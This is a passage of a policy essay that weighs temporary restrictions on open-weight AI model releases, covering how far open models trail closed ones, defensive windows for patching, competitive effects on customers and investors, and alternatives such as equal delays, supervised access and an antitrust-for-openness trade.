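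### If the danger outlasts the date

The main objection to expiry dates is that a danger can outlast them. Lawmakers may also let a useful law lapse by accident. A US programme required about 3,200 facilities with dangerous chemicals to protect those chemicals from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme's authority expired. Two years later Congress had still not restored it, although terrorists were still interested in such chemicals.

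When parts of the Patriot Act expired on June 1, 2015, Congress restored most of them the next day and the agencies lost little. A one-day lapse in a restriction on releasing open weights could do more harm, because a developer could publish a dangerous model that day and restoring the law would then achieve almost nothing. Developers would know the expiry date in advance and could have several restricted models ready.

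This is a strong argument against a very short expiry date for the whole law, but a much weaker one against short restrictions on individual models, because a regulator that already has test results can renew those restrictions without waiting for Congress. For example, the law that creates the tests could last five years, and each restriction 90 days. Lawmakers would then have several years of evidence when they voted on renewing the law, and incumbents would have to defend each restriction with new facts long before that vote.

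In case Congress still misses the five-year date, the law could allow one 30-day extension of existing restrictions while lawmakers finish their work. The extension should cover only models that have already failed a test, and nobody should be able to renew it. Without those limits, it could keep restrictions in force for months after the law expired, as the court's approvals did for Section 702.

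## Would leading firms keep their advantage after a temporary restriction ended?

After a single short delay, leading firms would probably lose most of their advantage within a year or two, as long as the delayed developer survived and its customers could switch easily. But if regulators delayed each new open-weight model, the advantage could last indefinitely, even if every delay ended on time.

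Suppose open-weight models normally arrive four months after the closed models they match, and regulators delay each one by another three months. Customers then always wait seven months for a free alternative, although no single restriction lasts longer than three months. A moving threshold does little to shorten this wait, because the most capable new open-weight model will usually be above it.

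### How long is the window?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached its July 2026 estimate that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It first tested them on 70 short tasks, such as breaking encryption and finding flaws in websites. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

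AISI also had GLM-5.2 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a test it later gave Kimi K3. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

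Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. But GLM-5.2 had matched only the closed models of February and earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and its July results could not show how soon an open-weight model would repeat them.

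The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Its latest estimate of the gap is an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to May and also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cyber abilities for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The most recent figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which identifies when a publicly sold closed model first reached each open model's score on another general index.

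| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best Chinese open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best US open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | General | 177 days |

These numbers come from different tests, so they do not show whether the cyber gap widened again in the autumn. They suggest the lag is months rather than years, and longer for hacking than for general ability.

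Predictions that open-weight models would soon close the gap with leading firms' models have not come true. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a company blog post written in June, extended a trend line from one benchmark and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. The post meant this forecast as a joke, and it also reported that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When December 3 came, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still three months behind. He adds that leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models could be further behind what those companies use themselves.

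### How much time can one country add?

A national restriction improves safety only until somebody outside its reach publishes an equally dangerous model. Suppose a domestic developer would publish on day *d*, a foreign developer publishes an equivalent on day *f*, and the restriction lasts *R* days. Defenders gain at most

min(*R*, *f* − *d*)

days, and nothing if the foreign model came first.

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available to download since November 4, scores higher on Raschka's index. A US rule delaying Ergo's release by six months would probably have given defenders no extra time, while American closed developers would have had one fewer rival during the delay. But the index measures general ability. Ergo could still be better than Kimi at a particular dangerous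 task, and a regulator would have to test for that.

The restriction helps defenders more if the American model is ahead of foreign open-weight models. If it leads them all by two months, a six-month restriction gives defenders two months before a comparable foreign model is released. The remaining four months mostly benefit closed developers, unless the regulator lifts the restriction once the foreign model is released.

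Lambert argued in July that a US ban would achieve little unless China banned the same models, because an attacker could still download them very easily. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world was far from reaching one. He also expected any threshold for government review to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because developers of closed models lobby more effectively. If he is right, a restriction that initially treated open and closed models equally would increasingly favor closed ones.

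Foreign developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, as Zhipu is known abroad, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a very permissive licence. Anthropic's researchers report that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks is enough to warn software companies, but defenders can't repair much in that time.

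### Which defences fit into a few months?

Mythos Preview provides the best evidence of what a window can achieve. Anthropic limited it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that models with similar abilities had arrived, including GLM-5.3. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that its limited release worked, and the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't measure how many people installed the fixes. The window also existed because Anthropic restricted its own product and other developers needed time to catch up, not because of a law on open weights.

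Programmers can often fix a flaw within days, but the fix can help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A temporary restriction therefore works better if software companies also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

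Many users are slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts two months later. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects cheap offensive AI to do the most damage to industrial systems and connected devices, such as old security cameras and heating controls. Their owners rarely update them and often don't know how many they have. Replacing such equipment can take years, so a six-month window would mostly protect well-run companies and the customers who use their software.

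Biological defences usually take even longer. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines in Europe and America until December. Even that was exceptionally fast, helped by enormous public spending and years of earlier coronavirus research. Some measures are quicker, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what customers buy. But a restriction long enough to prepare vaccines and stockpiles for a new threat would last years, and would damage competition much more than a short delay for patching software.

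### How could a short delay have lasting effects?

The simplest way for a leading firm to keep its advantage is to sign customers to long contracts. Suppose a hospital chain wants to run an open-weight model in April, can't get it because of a restriction, and signs a three-year contract with a closed developer. When the weights are released in October, the chain is no longer looking for a supplier. In 1953 a federal judge found that the United Shoe Machinery Corporation's ten-year leases of machines to shoe factories helped it keep rivals out, and ordered shorter leases. AI contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to tell how many last for years, but many customers pay only for what they use and can leave at any time.

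Even without a contract, a customer that changes models has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and correct new mistakes. Such work can strongly discourage switching in digital markets. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. Language models are easier to replace than cloud services because many sellers accept requests in the same format and customers usually have less stored data to move.

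Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some evidence of how easily developers switch. In its survey, half of developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. A company that already uses both can shift work between them without setting up either from scratch. In August, DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter is built for switching, so its customers probably switch more readily than most. US companies also moved quickly to Chinese models in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos.

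Mozilla, which favours open models, also found that they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had stopped using open models complained mainly about the work of running them rather than the cost. Delaying the release of weights could make this worse, because nobody outside the company that made the model can build tools for the weights while they are private.

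Closed developers can also see which customer requests their models handle badly and train the next model to do better. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google received nine times as many search queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this volume of data helped protect its monopoly. But access to usage data is a weaker reason to expect lasting harm from a release restriction. The leading AI companies do not train on business customers' data by default. Open-weight developers get little usage data even without a restriction, since many customers run the models on their own computers, and the Chinese developers have nearly caught up anyway.

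Approval by a large customer may last longer. Mozilla notes that sellers of closed models usually include security certification, support for US health-privacy rules and promises not to keep customers' data. A bank that has spent six months checking one supplier will be reluctant to check another. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US government agencies a year's access for $1, which makes most commercial sense if the agencies remain customers afterwards. But a customer can withdraw approval quickly, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

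Losing investors may do open-weight developers more lasting damage than losing customers, because a startup that runs out of money can't win its customers back later. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect. A restriction on open weights could similarly shift investment to closed developers. So far, investment has continued. Reflection raised $2 billion before it had released a public model, and Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. Investors would probably tolerate one delay with a firm end date better than a series of delays.

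Leading firms can also use a restricted model for their own research. A rule against publication still lets the restricted developer use its model internally too, so this advantage is easy to overstate. University researchers and small companies that would have built on the published weights lose the most. If a new model makes research 25% faster, a company that has it six months before its rivals gains about six weeks of extra progress. That could lengthen the open-weight lag from four months to five and a half, and the difference would persist if the company used its lead to develop the next model sooner.

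Low prices are the strongest reason to expect customers to return to open models. AISI found that tasks which both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time cost an average of $15.17 with the closed model and $6.12 with the open one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that brought Anthropic most of its growth. They also note that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's paid interface had handled at the end of March. Some investors now fear that open models will destroy closed developers' profit margins. But open models may not stay this cheap. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for generated text in August, the first such rise by an open-weight developer.

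A leading product can lose its advantage quickly when a cheap equivalent arrives, as has happened with medicines. Henry Grabowski and colleagues studied brand-name drugs that first faced generic copies in 2011 and 2012, and found that after a year the brands kept an average of only 16% of the market by volume. Pharmacists can often substitute a generic automatically, whereas AI customers have to decide to switch, and two AI models are never identical. Services like OpenRouter make the two markets more alike by making it easier to switch models.

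### A six-month delay in numbers

In a hypothetical case, an open-weight developer has 1,000 customers, each paying $20,000 a year for hosting and support. A regulator delays the developer's new model by six months, and 400 customers immediately leave for a closed developer. The open-weight developer loses $4 million in revenue during the delay.

After the release, a fixed share *r* of the customers who are still missing comes back by the end of each half-year. After *n* half-years, the number still missing is

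400 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Share returning each half-year | Still missing after one year | Still missing after two years | Time for the loss to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1 | Less than six months |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | Six months |
| 20% | 256 | 164 | About 19 months |
| 5% | 361 | 326 | Nearly seven years |

The rate at which customers return determines whether the closed developer's advantage fades. The number who leave at the start affects only the size of that advantage. If 200 left instead of 400, half as many customers would be missing at each point, but the loss would take just as long to shrink.

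In a fast-growing market, newcomers' choices can matter more than the customers who left. Suppose the market doubles every year, so that without the delay the open developer would have had 4,000 customers after two years. If newcomers choose on price and quality, the 326 missing customers in the worst case are only 8% of that total. But newcomers may ask existing customers what they use. If the developer therefore also loses 40% of the 3,000 new customers it would have won, its total shortfall is about 1,530 customers, or 38%.

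The developer also has to survive long enough for its customers to return. Suppose its costs are $10 million every half-year, the same as its revenue before the delay. It needs $4 million in reserve to reach the release date. If a fifth of its missing customers return by the end of each half-year, it loses another $7.2 million in the first year after the release. A company without that money closes, and its customers then cannot return, however much they liked the product.

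Nobody seems to have measured this rate for AI models. A payments company could estimate it from the suspension of Fable by counting how many of Anthropic's customers left for Chinese models in June and how many had returned by the autumn. The estimate would be imperfect, because it would measure loyalty to a closed developer after a suspension of less than three weeks, but it would be better than the guesses a regulator would otherwise have to use.

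### Delaying closed models too

A government could remove much of the advantage by making closed developers wait as well. Suppose a closed model would be released on day 0 and a matching open-weight model on day 120. If the government delays only the open model by 90 days, the closed developer has 210 days without a free rival. If it delays both by 90 days, the closed model is released on day 90 and the open one on day 210, so the gap is still 120 days.

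An equal delay also gives closed developers much less reason to lobby for a longer one, because they would have to wait as long as their rivals. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument about government review, that any reason to supervise safety controls on closed models also applies to open ones. The White House's voluntary August framework delays only closed models.

The objection to delaying closed models equally is that it may deprive defenders of a useful tool without much gain in safety, since a developer can still withdraw a closed model after release. The government could let vetted defenders use both kinds of model during the delay. But if defenders pay for access, closed developers start winning customers early, so open-weight developers should be able to sell supervised access to the same defenders on the same terms. Equal delay could also slow open-weight developers, because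 some of them learn from closed models after release.

Gold (2026), a software engineer, goes much further in *An open letter to Dario*, proposing that any AI model a company offers to the public must have open weights. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day the model launched. Gold believes this would slow development because the leading companies would have to give up so much. The rule would weaken their hold on customers, but it would also eliminate the safety window. Because it exempts internal models, companies would have a reason to keep their most capable systems to themselves.

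### Access during the delay

Another remedy is to give competitors and researchers supervised access before anyone can download the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, proposes a version of this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. As SmarterX describes it, the developer first offers the model through a monitored interface, widens access only as evidence supports it, and may eventually publish the weights. The developer can earn money and hear from customers during the delay, so fewer would leave. Other companies could prepare their tools before publication, which would help customers return.

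The terms of access matter as much as access itself. Z.ai argued in August that advanced tools for cyber defence should reach small security teams and developers of open-source software, according to Baptista and Chen. It presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos, whose developer chose who could use it. If developers of closed models choose who gets access, they can favour their best customers and exclude potential competitors. A regulator could instead publish the conditions and admit anyone who met them. University researchers should be free to publish their findings unless the details would help an attacker.

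Supervised access cannot replace the weights for everyone. Some hospitals want to run a model on their own computers so that patients' records never leave the building, and some researchers need to examine the weights directly. Supervised access also requires the developer to pay for servers and monitoring, which is easier for Amazon than for a startup. A government that imposed the delay could reasonably pay some of the hosting costs.

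To help customers return after the delay, the law could also let anyone who signed a contract for a closed model during the restriction cancel it without penalty in the six months after the rival's weights became public. The EU's Data Act already bars cloud providers from requiring more than two months' notice before a customer switches. A right to cancel would cost the government almost nothing. More customers would return, but not all of them, because the right would not help with staff training or supplier checks.

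### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

The government could ask the leading AI companies for open weights in exchange for an antitrust exemption they have requested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law, the law against conspiring to restrict competition, which would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

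The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes such a trade. Companies that claimed antitrust protection could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper argues that many developers now choose Chinese models because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

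The trade addresses the incumbents' advantage directly, because customers would regularly get cheaper alternatives to closed models. A closed developer that lobbied to restrict other companies' open weights would also make its own commitments harder to keep.

The benefit of this would depend on the release schedule. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier. If OpenAI published models that were a year behind, they would appeal mainly to customers who refuse to use Chinese ones and would do little to hold down the price of the newest models. A delay of three or four months would be far more useful, but it would cost OpenAI much more and leave defenders less time.

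A company that would rather not publish could also submit a version likely to fail the independent evaluation, then blame the test for the delay. The agreement should therefore require the company to submit a safer version within a fixed time or lose its antitrust protection. Independent open-weight startups such as Reflection could also suffer, because they would have to compete with regular free releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can fund those releases from their other sales. Customers would gain from lower prices, but the same few companies might dominate both markets.

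It is also unclear how much the companies would give up for the exemption. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A 1984 law, for example, limits the damages that registered research ventures can face. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about an exemption, with "no exemption is needed" as one possible answer.

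If Miller is right, a narrow exemption for sharing security information is worth little, and few companies would publish their models to get it. A broad exemption would be worth much more because it would let competitors agree to slow down, but it could also let them agree to compete less, which would create a new competition problem while trying to solve another. Offering an exemption in exchange for publication looks most promising if the exemption covers only named security activities, the schedule is short, and a regulator can see what the companies discuss.

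### Is the window worth its cost?

People who favour a window point out that attackers adapt faster than most defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. He says a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman also warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI sells closed models, but the argument does not depend on that. If a three-month delay prevents even one attack the size of WannaCry, which cost billions of dollars, it may easily justify a startup losing several million dollars in revenue.

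Opponents reply that defenders need the same models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says in the same Next Web article that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. The July industry letter agreed with Delangue, and Lambert argues that broad access makes people safer, whereas delays hold back only those who obey them. Their argument is persuasive when an equally good foreign model is already public, but weaker when a model is clearly ahead of every public one, because supervised access can give defenders much of the benefit before attackers get the weights.

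Others, including Anthropic in July, would rather restrict chips than ban open weights. Chip controls could lengthen the window by slowing Chinese developers, while leaving American open-weight developers free to publish. They would also shield American closed developers for far longer than six months. The evidence for chip controls is mixed. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities shrank between 2025 and 2026. It might have shrunk faster without the controls.

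Hedlin would prefer the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. This would increase competition, but users can remove the safeguards from American models too.

Rules on use would punish people who use a model to attack others, but would not restrict publishing the model. They would place almost no burden on honest open-weight developers. However, threats of punishment do little to deter criminals in countries that will not arrest them. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so governments could also require companies that rent out servers to verify their customers' identities. That would make misuse harder for a while. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year, so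 an attacker could then get that performance without renting a server.
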